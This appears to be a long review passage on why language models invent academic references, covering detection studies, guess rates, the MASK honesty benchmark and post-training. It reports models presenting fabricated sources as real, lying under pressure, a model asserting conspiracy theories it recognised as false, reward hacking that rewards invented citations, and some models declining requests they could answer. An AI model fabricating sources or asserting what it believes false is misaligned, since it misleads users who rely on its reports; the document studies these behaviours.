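Both kinds of question worked fairly well for GPT-4. The plainest direct question had an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so GPT-4 put about one pair in eight in the wrong order. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test 1. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect question worked better than the direct ones. Neither kind worked well for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models. Combining the two kinds gave the best results for every model.

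The direct questions tended to miss inventions with plausible, generic titles, such as a survey of a subject that nobody had surveyed. The indirect question missed some that resembled a famous book. In all three sessions, GPT-4 credited its invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two of the three, it also credited the invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization* to John Tukey, who wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis*. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the general point that comparing a model's answers can't expose an error if the model is overconfident about it.

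The indirect question can also make a real paper look invented, because a model may recognise a title without remembering who wrote it. This could be common, since models often get some of a real paper's authors wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model "can be said to 'know'" when it is inventing references. They suggest that the cause may be how models generate text rather than what they have learned. This fits Kalai and Vempala's argument, but the evidence comes mainly from the three best models of 2023, and only from computer science.

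### Repetition and agreement

Later work has mostly looked for consistency in other ways. SelfCheckGPT, a well-known method, asks a model the same thing several times. Its premise, as *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes it, is that well-founded statements should recur, while invented ones should contradict each other.

Naser's results fit this premise. References a model gave in only one of three runs of the same prompt matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or more. The difference was even larger for agreement between models. Titles from only one of the ten models matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more.

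This makes sense if the models recall real papers and invent the rest, since an invented reference will vary by chance each time.

The true contrast is probably smaller, though, because Naser's strict cut-off rejects many real papers with slightly wrong titles. A model may get a real paper's title wrong in a different way in every run, so the title neither repeats nor passes the cut-off. If the comparison includes the prompts that supplied a list of papers, some models cited the same real papers because they were given the same list. Related models don't provide independent evidence either. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs shared 15% to 25%.

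The order of a list can also reflect how well a model remembers each paper. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on computer science topics. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, and accuracy fell sharply after that. One Qwen model got 55% of titles right when asked for 5 references, but only 34% when asked for 15. The models seem to start with the papers they remember best and keep adding references after they run out of papers they remember.

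A model writing a single answer can't compare it with the answers it would have given in other runs. It does compute how likely each continuation is, so some information about its uncertainty exists while it writes. But the finished reference looks the same whether the model gave the first author's name a probability of 95% or 5%.

### Obscure papers and papers that never existed

Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to study when models decline to answer. For art and research, they asked the same kinds of question about invented items and real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", which doesn't exist. Another asked for the DOI of a real paper on blood plasma donors that had six citations. The other questions asked about invented or extremely obscure facts in geography,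 history and science, including the height of the imaginary Mount Everbriar.

In both art and research, the models declined more often when the item was invented and gave more false answers when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title usually has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often has some, which gives the model a chance of guessing correctly and makes it more likely to try.

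The models can therefore often detect unfamiliar titles. But recognising a title may also lead to a metadata error, if a model recalls that the paper exists but makes up its DOI.

Models may be worse at detecting invented references that they produced themselves. Fan and colleagues supplied the invented titles in this experiment, whereas a model builds its own titles from words to which it assigns high probability, so those titles should be more familiar to it.

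The models declined much more often here than when they wrote long answers with citations, so a model that declines to discuss an unfamiliar title might still invent one in a literature review. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.2 decline considerably more often, especially about obscure items, but made DeepSeek's models decline less often.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude that is active by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question mentions somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for "known entities" suppresses this circuit and the model answers. The model declines to answer when asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When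 the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

This mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model did not recall any of his papers. The paper it named is real, but the same misfire could produce an invented reference.

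If that explanation is right, the model expressed no doubt because treating the name as familiar suppressed that response, not because it was hiding its doubt. The same thing may happen with the obscure papers in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) explains how to find these signals by giving the model known names, such as Harry Potter, and made-up ones, such as Jaime Vasquez, and looking for the components that best separate the two groups.

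Ferrando et al. adjusted these components to make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. They had trained the autoencoders on the base model, but the components also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training used a signal the base model already had. A base model may therefore detect that a name is unfamiliar and still write about it, which is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's argument.

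The evidence is less clear for the rest of a reference than for names. Chen and colleagues had one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, read references it had written. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each title, author list, venue, year or DOI was correct. The probes scored AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on topics they had not seen in training. But a probe trained on one of these fields scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which is close to guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* also looks for a signal of fabrication inside models.

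If the model represented a whole reference as invented, we would expect a probe trained on titles to work somewhat on authors or DOIs. The poor transfer suggests the model has no such general signal, or at least none that a simple probe can find.

The probes may also have learned, in part, what wrong references look like. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, before the model had processed the text much, so it may have learned little more than which years are often wrong. The probe for authors already scored 0.892 at layer 8 and reached only 0.935 at its best.

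A detector can evidently do well using only the text of a reference, without any memory of the paper. Naser's best classifier, which had no access to a model or a database, separated matched references from unmatched ones with an AUC of 0.876. GPT-4 scored about the same on its own titles, though the two scores come from different data and the classifier saw authors and journals as well as titles. Matched references tended to be older, and 22% of them included "et al.", compared with 5% of unmatched ones. *PARALLAX* (2026) raises a similar concern about HaluEval, a test for hallucination detectors, because differences in wording can reveal the invented answers.

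Chen and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from changing the model's activity. They identified small groups of neurons associated with errors in each field, such as 224 out of 1.77 million for titles. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 59.9%. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so the improvement is six or seven titles. Making the title neurons four times as active reduced the share to 4.7%, but this may just reflect general damage, since the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

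### Doubt and belief

A score can separate real references from invented ones without showing whether the model believes that either kind exists. Suppose a model says that a paper exists nine times in ten for every real title and seven times in ten for every invented one. The AUC would be a perfect 1, yet the model would usually say that its invented papers exist. An invented reference could count as a lie only if the model consistently said, under neutral questioning, that the paper didn't exist. An AUC doesn't measure how often a model supplies such references.

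Answers that change from one session to the next are, if anything, evidence against a lie, because they suggest that the model has no settled belief. Kalai and Vempala remark that if the training data contained only facts, every falsehood would also be untruthful, or a "lie". But a made-up claim about someone's lunch, like most invented references, may be missing from the training data without contradicting anything in it.

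Some detectors don't distinguish lies from guesses. *D-Score* (2026) treats a claim as unsupported if the model either recognises it as false or is uncertain about it. That is sensible for warning readers, who should check the claim in both cases, but it doesn't help us decide whether the model was dishonest. *External Observers May See More Clearly* looks for one model's inventions in the internal activity of another, so even a perfect detector of this kind would reveal little about what the first model could have recognised.

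A model may also be unable to tell that a reference is doubtful until it has written the title. Agrawal and colleagues asked models about complete titles, but a model writing a reference has to produce the first words before there is a whole title to recognise. It could still check the reference afterwards, or add that it isn't sure the paper exists.

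## Does the rate measure honesty or only knowledge?

The fabrication rate mostly measures knowledge. Nearly all the models Topaz and colleagues tested gave a reference whether or not they could recall a real one, so their rates differ mainly because some models remember more papers than others. How often a model guesses when it can't recall a paper is a better guide to its honesty, although a model can improve that figure by declining requests it could have answered. People disagree about whether inventing a reference is dishonest.

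### Knowledge multiplied by guessing

A model invents a reference when it can't recall a suitable real one and answers anyway. The rate is therefore a product:

fabrication rate = share of requests the model cannot answer × share of those that it answers anyway

This is simple arithmetic rather than a finding from any study. The first factor depends on what the model knows, and the second on what it does when its knowledge runs out. Only the second has much to do with honesty. Consider three imaginary models:

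| Model | Cannot answer | Answers those anyway | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Y | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Z | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Model X has the lowest rate of invented references, although it never admits that it has no reference to give. Model Y admits this three times in four, but its rate is higher because it knows much less. For a lower rate than model X, it would have to guess in fewer than one in six of the cases it can't answer. Models Y and Z have the same rate, but Z guesses twice as often when it can't recall a paper.

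The formula assumes that a model gives a real reference whenever it can recall one, declines only when it can't, and never names a real paper by luck. Every failure to recall a paper then ends in either an invention or a refusal, so we can calculate the second factor from published counts:

guess rate = fabricated responses ÷ (fabricated responses + declined responses)

Ignoring lucky guesses is fairly safe for papers, though not for numbered laws. The assumption that models decline only when they have to is more doubtful.

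### Which models decline?

In the test by Topaz and colleagues, only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined often, saying they could not give reliable bibliographic information. Sixteen of the 26 models declined in at most 0.1% of their responses. The table gives the published shares for six models and the guess rates they imply.

| Model | Declined | Fabricated, of all responses | Fabricated, of answered responses | Guess rate |
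|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.1% | 10.2% | 21.3% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 18.5% | 18.6% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 32.7% | 38.4% | 69% |
| Ministral 3B | 0.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 100% |

Ministral 3B invented references almost seven times as often as GPT-5.5, but the two models have nearly the same guess rate. By this measure, GPT-5.5 did better because it knew more papers, not because it was more willing to admit ignorance. The same is true of most comparisons in the study, since 23 of the 26 models have guess rates of about 98% or higher.

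The exceptions are all Claude models, and two of them resemble the imaginary models X and Y. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented references two and a half times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had a lower guess rate. Ranking the two by fabrication rate would put Sonnet 4.5 first, even though it guesses more readily.

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models if we count every response, but the fourth lowest if we count only the responses in which it answered. The first rate is the chance that a request produces an invented reference. The second is the chance that a reference the model supplies is invented, which matters more to someone about to use the reference.

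### Declining what the model knows

Taken literally, the formula implies that Claude Opus 4.8 could not answer 62% of the requests, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out three months earlier. The newer model is unlikely to have known so much less, and it probably declined many requests for which it could have named a real paper.

When Claude Opus 4.8 did answer, it invented the paper 21.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6, which almost always answered. If Claude Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it had no real paper to offer, its answers should have been unusually reliable. The result is roughly what we would expect if it had declined about half of the requests regardless of what it knew. In that case, it would have lacked a real paper for 21.3% of requests and invented a paper in 47.9% of those cases.

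Its true guess rate could therefore be anywhere from 16% to about 48%. The study has too few responses from this model to narrow that range, with only 382 in total, of which about 39 were inventions. Even 48% is well below the rate for nearly every other model, so Claude Opus 4.8 seems to guess less, though perhaps not by as much as the calculated figure suggests.

However, some of these refusals may have been reasonable even if the model knew relevant papers. The prompt asked for the particular reference missing from a passage, which the model may not have been able to identify, and for most of the passages that reference had never existed.

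The refusals result at least partly from training. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that it trains its models to decline when they are not confident and to avoid inventing facts or sources. On four tests of factual recall without web search, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers of six Claude models, mainly by declining more often, not by getting more answers right.

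Claude Fable 5 shows the opposite pattern, much like model X. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 came first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge across many subjects, but 15th on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. That measure is close to a guess rate for ordinary facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on the same test and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Some of the extra right answers may be to questions that Mythos 5 declined unnecessarily.

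Researchers don't have to estimate what a model knows if they ask only about things it can't know. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to give the exact command for software that did not appear in its training data. The model can't look the command up, so it should admit that it doesn't know. The first factor in the formula is then 100%, so the share of made-up answers equals the guess rate. Claude Opus 4.8 had a near-perfect score, more than ten times better than Claude Opus 4.7. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score, so researchers also need to include questions that the model can answer.

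A guess rate also does not reflect how a model words its answer. Topaz and colleagues sorted responses into four classes, none of which covers a reference given with a warning that the paper may not exist. If the title matched nothing, such a response would count as fabricated, even though the model had warned the user.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

Ren and colleagues designed MASK to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable statement, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking for text that would help somebody more if a figure were different. Some prompts test whether the model will invent or alter statistics, which is probably the closest thing in MASK to inventing a reference.

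To find out what the model believes, the researchers then ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts they also ask two related questions. A second language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. If the answers to the neutral questions are consistent and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the model has lied.

The true poverty rate was 11.4%. A model that consistently gives 15% when asked neutrally, and also writes 15% under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. A model that consistently gives 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes 5% under pressure is lying, even though its belief is accurate. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief raise the score.

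The procedure seems to work reasonably well. It agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the program's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

Ren and colleagues compared these scores with the amount of computation used to train 27 models. Accuracy rose with computation, with a Spearman rank correlation of 87.3%, where 100% would mean identical rankings. Honesty fell as computation increased, with a correlation of −59.9%. If we judged honesty by accuracy, we would therefore tend to rate the models that lied most under pressure as the most honest.

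The fall in honesty among larger models is partly a result of the scoring. Small models often have no consistent belief to contradict, so they can't lie under this definition. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, lied in only 13.1% of cases, less often than any other model, but it also stated its belief under pressure in only 13.9%. The correlation is weaker when the researchers leave out cases without a belief, and it disappears if they also count a model as lying when it lies in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. So the evidence that larger models were no more honest is stronger than the evidence that they were less honest.

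Three models appear both in these results and in the test by Topaz and colleagues, though perhaps in slightly different versions. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lied at almost the same rate under pressure (42.9%, 44.5% and 45.3%). But GPT-4o-mini, which had the least accurate beliefs of the three, invented references in 83.4% of its responses, compared with 33.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.9% for GPT-4o. With so few models this could be a coincidence, but we would expect this pattern if the fabrication rate depended mostly on knowledge.

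### How newer models score

In early 2025, the share of lies among ten leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, giving honesty scores of 73.4% and 37.0%. Some models now score much higher. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which is based on 500 unpublished examples, lists scores from about 42% to 96%, including 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning and 49.7% for Llama 4 Maverick.

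On the published examples, *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic places Claude Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. These gains may slightly overstate the improvement, because people wrote the prompts to catch out a particular group of older models, as Scale Labs explains.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, had a lower honesty score than the company's other models since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to assert conspiracy theories, such as that the moon landing was faked, when its instructions called for them. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claims were false but treated them as "low-harm". This is much more direct evidence that a model did not believe what it wrote than is usually available for an invented reference.

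A model can also do well on MASK while guessing at references. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely contradicted its own beliefs under pressure, yet it almost never declined to give a reference. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the calculated guess rate fell from 98% to 16%, while the MASK score could have risen by at most about five points. Whatever training made the later model decline more often had much less effect on what MASK measures.

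In another test, which is closer to the case of references, Anthropic asks a model whether an invented thing exists and separately asks a question that assumes it does. Anthropic considers the model dishonest if it denies that the thing exists but answers the second question as if it did. That seems right, and the same test would work for papers. But the published score is the share of false assumptions that the model rejects in both cases. A model that mistakenly believes the thing exists would also lose marks, so the score still depends partly on knowledge.

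### Is an invented reference an honest mistake?

One view is that an invented reference is normally an honest error. Ren and colleagues distinguish hallucination from lying because a liar must believe the statement is false. Anthropic describes a fabricated citation as a "knowledge-calibration problem" and discusses it separately from cases where a model knows the truth but a prompt gives it a reason not to say it. An ordinary request for a reference gives the model no such reason.

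Keeping the two apart also matters in practice, because if people treat every invention as dishonest, developers can present better recall as greater honesty. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents a gain in ability as evidence of safer behaviour. They point out that in 2023 Anthropic defined its honesty tests as checking whether models gave accurate and factual information. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Ministral 3B shows how misleading this could be for references, because GPT-5.5's much lower rate has almost nothing to do with how often it declines.

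The opposing view is that a model is dishonest if it presents a guess as a source, even if it doesn't believe the paper is fictitious. A full reference conveys certainty, and a model that isn't certain could decline to give one or add a warning. Models often show signs of doubt when they invent references, so in many cases they could have reported some uncertainty.

Some of the same sources support this view. In an online discussion of MASK, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure lies of omission, which it counts as evasion even though they can manipulate what a user believes. Leaving out doubts about a reference is arguably such an omission. Anthropic includes not inventing sources in its description of how it trains models to be honest, and the definition of honesty it uses to grade its models' conduct requires them to be calibrated. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*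 describes admitting ignorance of facts as one kind of honesty and admitting mistakes after finishing a task as another.

Both sides can accept that a model made an honest mistake if it consistently answers, when asked neutrally, that the paper exists, and that it lied if it consistently answers that the paper doesn't exist. They disagree only about references for which its answers vary, which may well be the majority.

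For those cases, the second view seems more convincing, at least when the model has some usable sign of its own doubt and the user hasn't asked for a guess. Topaz and colleagues asked for a complete reference, including an identifier, which a model could take as a request for its best attempt. Naser, by contrast, told models to cite only papers they were confident existed. A model that guesses after that instruction more clearly misrepresents how sure it is, though this is still a lesser fault than stating something it consistently denies when asked neutrally.

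A guess rate can't separate a confident false memory from a wild guess, because it counts both the same way. Asking the model how sure it is would help. If it gives each of a hundred references a 30% chance of being real, and 30 of them are, it has described its uncertainty well even though it fabricated the other 70. If it claims to be 90% sure of a reference but names a different paper each time it answers the same request, it is probably overstating its confidence.

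## Does the rate fall with larger models and more training?

Larger models usually invent fewer references than smaller ones from the same family, because they retain information about more papers. Newer models do not always invent fewer than the ones they replace. Post-training can raise the rate. In one study of three models, the share of responses with an invented reference rose from under 10% before post-training to between 41% and 53% after it, mainly because the models began to cite far more often.

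### Larger models

Topaz and colleagues tested models of different sizes from several developers, and each developer's smallest model gave a verifiable reference least often. Among Alibaba's three Qwen3 models, the share of responses with a verifiable reference rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 12.9% at 235 billion. The share was 13.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among Meta's Llama 4 models, it was 2.2% for Scout and 36.5% for the larger Maverick.

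These models hardly ever declined, so the differences between them mostly reflect their knowledge. But a larger model may do better partly because it reproduces more of the identifiers needed to verify a reference, and reproducing them would not lower its fabrication rate.

Naser also compared two pairs of models that differ in size and two pairs from successive generations. The table gives the share of references counted as invented at each cut-off.

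| Comparison | Cut-off of 80 | Cut-off of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Size: Llama 4 Scout to Maverick | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% |
| Size: GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% |
| Generation: GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% |
| Generation: Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5 | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% |

The effect of size is similar at both cut-offs. Scout's rate is about one and a half times that of the larger Maverick, and GPT-5-nano's is about twice that of the larger GPT-5-mini.

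Commercial models of different sizes may also differ in their training. Zain Naboulsi made a cleaner comparison in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using two open assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 with the same post-training recipe, Tülu 3. The version with 8 billion parameters invented a reference in 52.8% of responses, and the version with 70 billion did so in 40.7%. Making the model almost nine times larger cut the rate by less than a quarter. Both versions gave references in slightly more than 80% of responses, so the larger one did not improve by citing less.

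Size seems to add knowledge more than honesty. That would fit the MASK results, where accuracy rose with training computation and honesty did not.

### Newer models

Comparing generations of models is harder. Topaz and colleagues warn that a newer model may do better partly because its training data extends later and so includes papers published too late for its predecessor's. That gain would disappear if researchers asked only about papers old enough to be in both models' training data.

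The rate falls from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini at the stricter cut-off, but only from 16.7% to 9.3% at the looser one. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a drop in near-matches, from 2,237 to 75, and most near-matches are real papers cited with small mistakes.

GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, so papers chosen from the lists that Naser supplied probably make up a larger share of its total. The overall rate could therefore have fallen even if GPT-5-mini were no better at recalling papers. If both models chose five papers from every list, GPT-5-mini invented up to 63% of the references it recalled at the looser cut-off, compared with 27% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini's figure would be lower if it chose fewer papers from some lists.

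Claude Haiku got worse at both cut-offs. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have trained the newer model to be cautious in a way that did not carry over to explicit requests for references, included less academic material in its training data, or developed it without testing citations. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

At the strict cut-off, Haiku 4.5 invented about as many references as Haiku 3.5 (3,885 compared with 3,781) but gave fewer confirmed ones (2,949 compared with 3,964). Its rate rose mostly because it named fewer real papers. The real papers it named were also less famous, with a median of 362 citations compared with 743 for Haiku 3.5. GPT-5-mini named more famous papers than GPT-4o-mini, with a median of 1,036 citations compared with 743. A model that attempts less famous papers will make more mistakes even if its memory is just as good, so part of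 the contrast between the two families may come from which papers the models tried to name.

### More citations, more inventions

A rate per reference also doesn't show how many references a model gives. Son and colleagues checked the sources that open models mentioned while solving research-level mathematics problems. They compared four older models with newer ones from the same developers. The numbers are averages over 90 solutions per model.

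| Older to newer model | Mentions per solution | Fakes per solution | Share of mentions that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 to V4-Pro | 4.9 to 57.8 | 0.5 to 11.6 | 10.2% to 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 to K2.6 | 1.9 to 60.0 | 0.1 to 8.3 | 5.3% to 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B to Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 to 36.7 | 1.4 to 7.7 | 21.5% to 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B to Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 to 32.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 22.2% to 14.7% |

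The number of fakes per solution rose in every pair, though only slightly in the last. Across all four pairs combined, the share of mentions that were fake fell from about 19% to 17%, but the number of fakes per solution rose fivefold. The share alone would make the newer models look slightly better.

Size had a similar effect in the older Qwen generation. The 235-billion-parameter model had about the same share of fake references as the 30-billion one, but it produced more than three times as many fakes per solution because it mentioned more sources.

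Son and colleagues conjecture that search training is responsible. Developers now often train models with a search tool and reward them for supporting claims with retrieved sources. A model may learn to cite routinely and, when it has no search tool, invent the references it would normally retrieve.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward of this kind for a system that writes research reports. One part of the score is the share of citations that match a retrieved source, and that part is zero if the answer cites nothing. A judge also considers whether each uncited claim needed a citation. Such a reward penalises invented sources during training. For the conjecture to be right, a model would have to keep citing sources but stop limiting itself to those it had retrieved. This seems possible, because a model without search has retrieved nothing.

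Son and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, since the generations also differ in size, data and the rest of their training. The habit also can't be completely automatic, because in three of the pairs the share of solutions with citation-like phrases rose by 30 to 80 percentage points on research-level problems but stayed low on problems from AIME, the high-school competition. The counts come from the models' written reasoning and do not adjust for its length, so part of the increase may be due to newer models writing more. A direct test would train only one of two copies of a model with search, then compare them without the search tool.

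### Following a model through post-training

Naboulsi asked whether invented references are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training measure while doing worse at what the measure was meant to capture. An evaluator who likes well-sourced answers but never checks the sources will reward an invented reference as much as a real one.

The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal court cases, academic papers and medical papers. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works and 100 concerned real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations. The other 100 concerned works that did not exist, so they had no correct answer. To make sure of this, Naboulsi rejected any invented work whose title closely resembled a real one in four indexes.

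Naboulsi tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Four came from each of two sizes of Llama 3.1, and four from OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The first checkpoint of each model was the base model. The second followed supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The third followed preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters preferred. The last was the finished assistant, which for the two Llama models followed a round of reinforcement learning.

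Every checkpoint answered every question from memory under four prompts, giving 43,200 responses. One prompt contained only the question. The other three added either a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, or a request, with no mention of sources, for at least three detailed paragraphs.

| Model | Gave a reference | Gave an invented reference | Invented, among responses with a reference |
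|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B, final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from its counts. For OLMo 2 and the larger Llama, when the base models gave a reference, they invented one about as often as the finished assistants did, so nearly all of the increase comes from citing more. Naboulsi also points out that the base models often ignored the request for citations and were not being more careful.

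The smaller Llama did get worse, from 44% to 65%. But its responses with references also averaged more of them, 1.75 instead of 1.24, and a response counts as fabricated if any reference in it is invented. If each reference had the same independent chance of being invented at both stages, the extra references alone would raise the share to about 56%.

The abstract gives a larger increase, from 4.8% to 56.7%, and describes it as "across the board". Those figures are statistical model estimates for only the questions about obscure real works. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the estimates became 8.1% and 44.8%.

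Most of the increase came early. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were already 34% for OLMo 2, 36% for the smaller Llama and 29% for the larger one. Preference optimisation raised them to 49%, 51% and 41%, and the final stage made almost no difference.

### What a request for citations does

Changing the prompt while keeping the model the same gave the clearest result. In post-trained models, asking for citations raised the estimated share of responses with an invented reference from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models, the same request lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8%, because they mostly stopped citing. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 when the three extra checkpoints are included.

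One of those extra checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like an assistant. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi does not know why. Perhaps its initial training text contained many examples of instructions and answers. A model that its developer labels "base" may still have the habits that post-training usually produces.

A request for citations may also lead to a longer answer, which has more room for references. The prompt asking for three paragraphs tests this. Post-trained models given that prompt invented a reference in 45.5% of responses, 28.4 percentage points less than when asked for citations, so length explains only part of the effect. But in an earlier pilot with a Claude Haiku model, the request for a long answer had the larger effect, so the result may not hold for commercial models, which the main study did not include.

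The next table shows the share of responses with an invented reference for each kind of question, with base and post-trained models combined.

| Question about | Question only | Citations requested | Long answer requested | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| An obscure real work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| A work that doesn't exist | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

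Asking for citations has its largest effect on questions about well-known works, which should be the easiest for the models. The wording of the prompt probably explains much of this. It asks for at least two academic citations, so a model that correctly recalls the famous paper still has to find another. The prompt suits court cases even less, since it asks for authors, a title and a venue or DOI. The rate for legal questions tripled from 17.9% to 53.7%. Some of the 47.8 points therefore come from asking for more references than the question calls for.

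Telling the models that they could express uncertainty cut invented references by almost three quarters for obscure works and works that don't exist. Evidently the models could hold back, but they didn't do so by default. They also withheld good references when given this option. Across all questions, the share of responses that gave references with none invented fell from about 34% to 21%.

### The prediction that failed

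Before testing any model, Naboulsi registered the main prediction that, if post-training rewards inventions, the rate should rise most steeply for obscure real works, whose references the model probably can't recall. A model that merely lacks knowledge should respond to obscure and nonexistent works alike, since it can't supply a correct reference for either.

The rate rose about as steeply for obscure works as for well-known ones. With 12 checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With 15, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. This is fairly good evidence that post-training does not affect the rate more for obscure works.

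The study's finding is weaker evidence against the explanation that models are rewarded for looking well sourced. An evaluator who never checks references can't tell whether a cited work is famous, obscure or nonexistent, and would reward all three equally. The simplest version of the reward explanation therefore predicts a general increase, which is what the study found.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to see what such an evaluator would favour. It scored answers only by how many references they contained, whether these followed a standard format, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. It preferred the finished OLMo 2 assistant to its base model in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of references, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties, so the preference model was evidently rewarding quantity. This shows what a careless reward would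 favour, but nobody used the preference model to train OLMo 2 or Llama, so the result doesn't show what their real rewards favoured.

A last experiment looked for signs of fabrication inside the smaller Tülu 3 assistant. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones did no better than guessing on references, with an AUC of 0.434. A probe trained on the model's own references reached 0.886 on references from other questions. That is within about a point of Naser's text-only classifier, so this probe too may have learned only what invented references look like. Naboulsi does not claim that the model knows which of its references are fake.

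### How reliable are the labels?

For most of the references, a language model with web search judged whether they existed, and its standard shifted partway through. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 references as fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, though the mix of references hardly changed. The model also searched less for a time, but the share it labelled as fabricated stayed high after its searching returned to normal.

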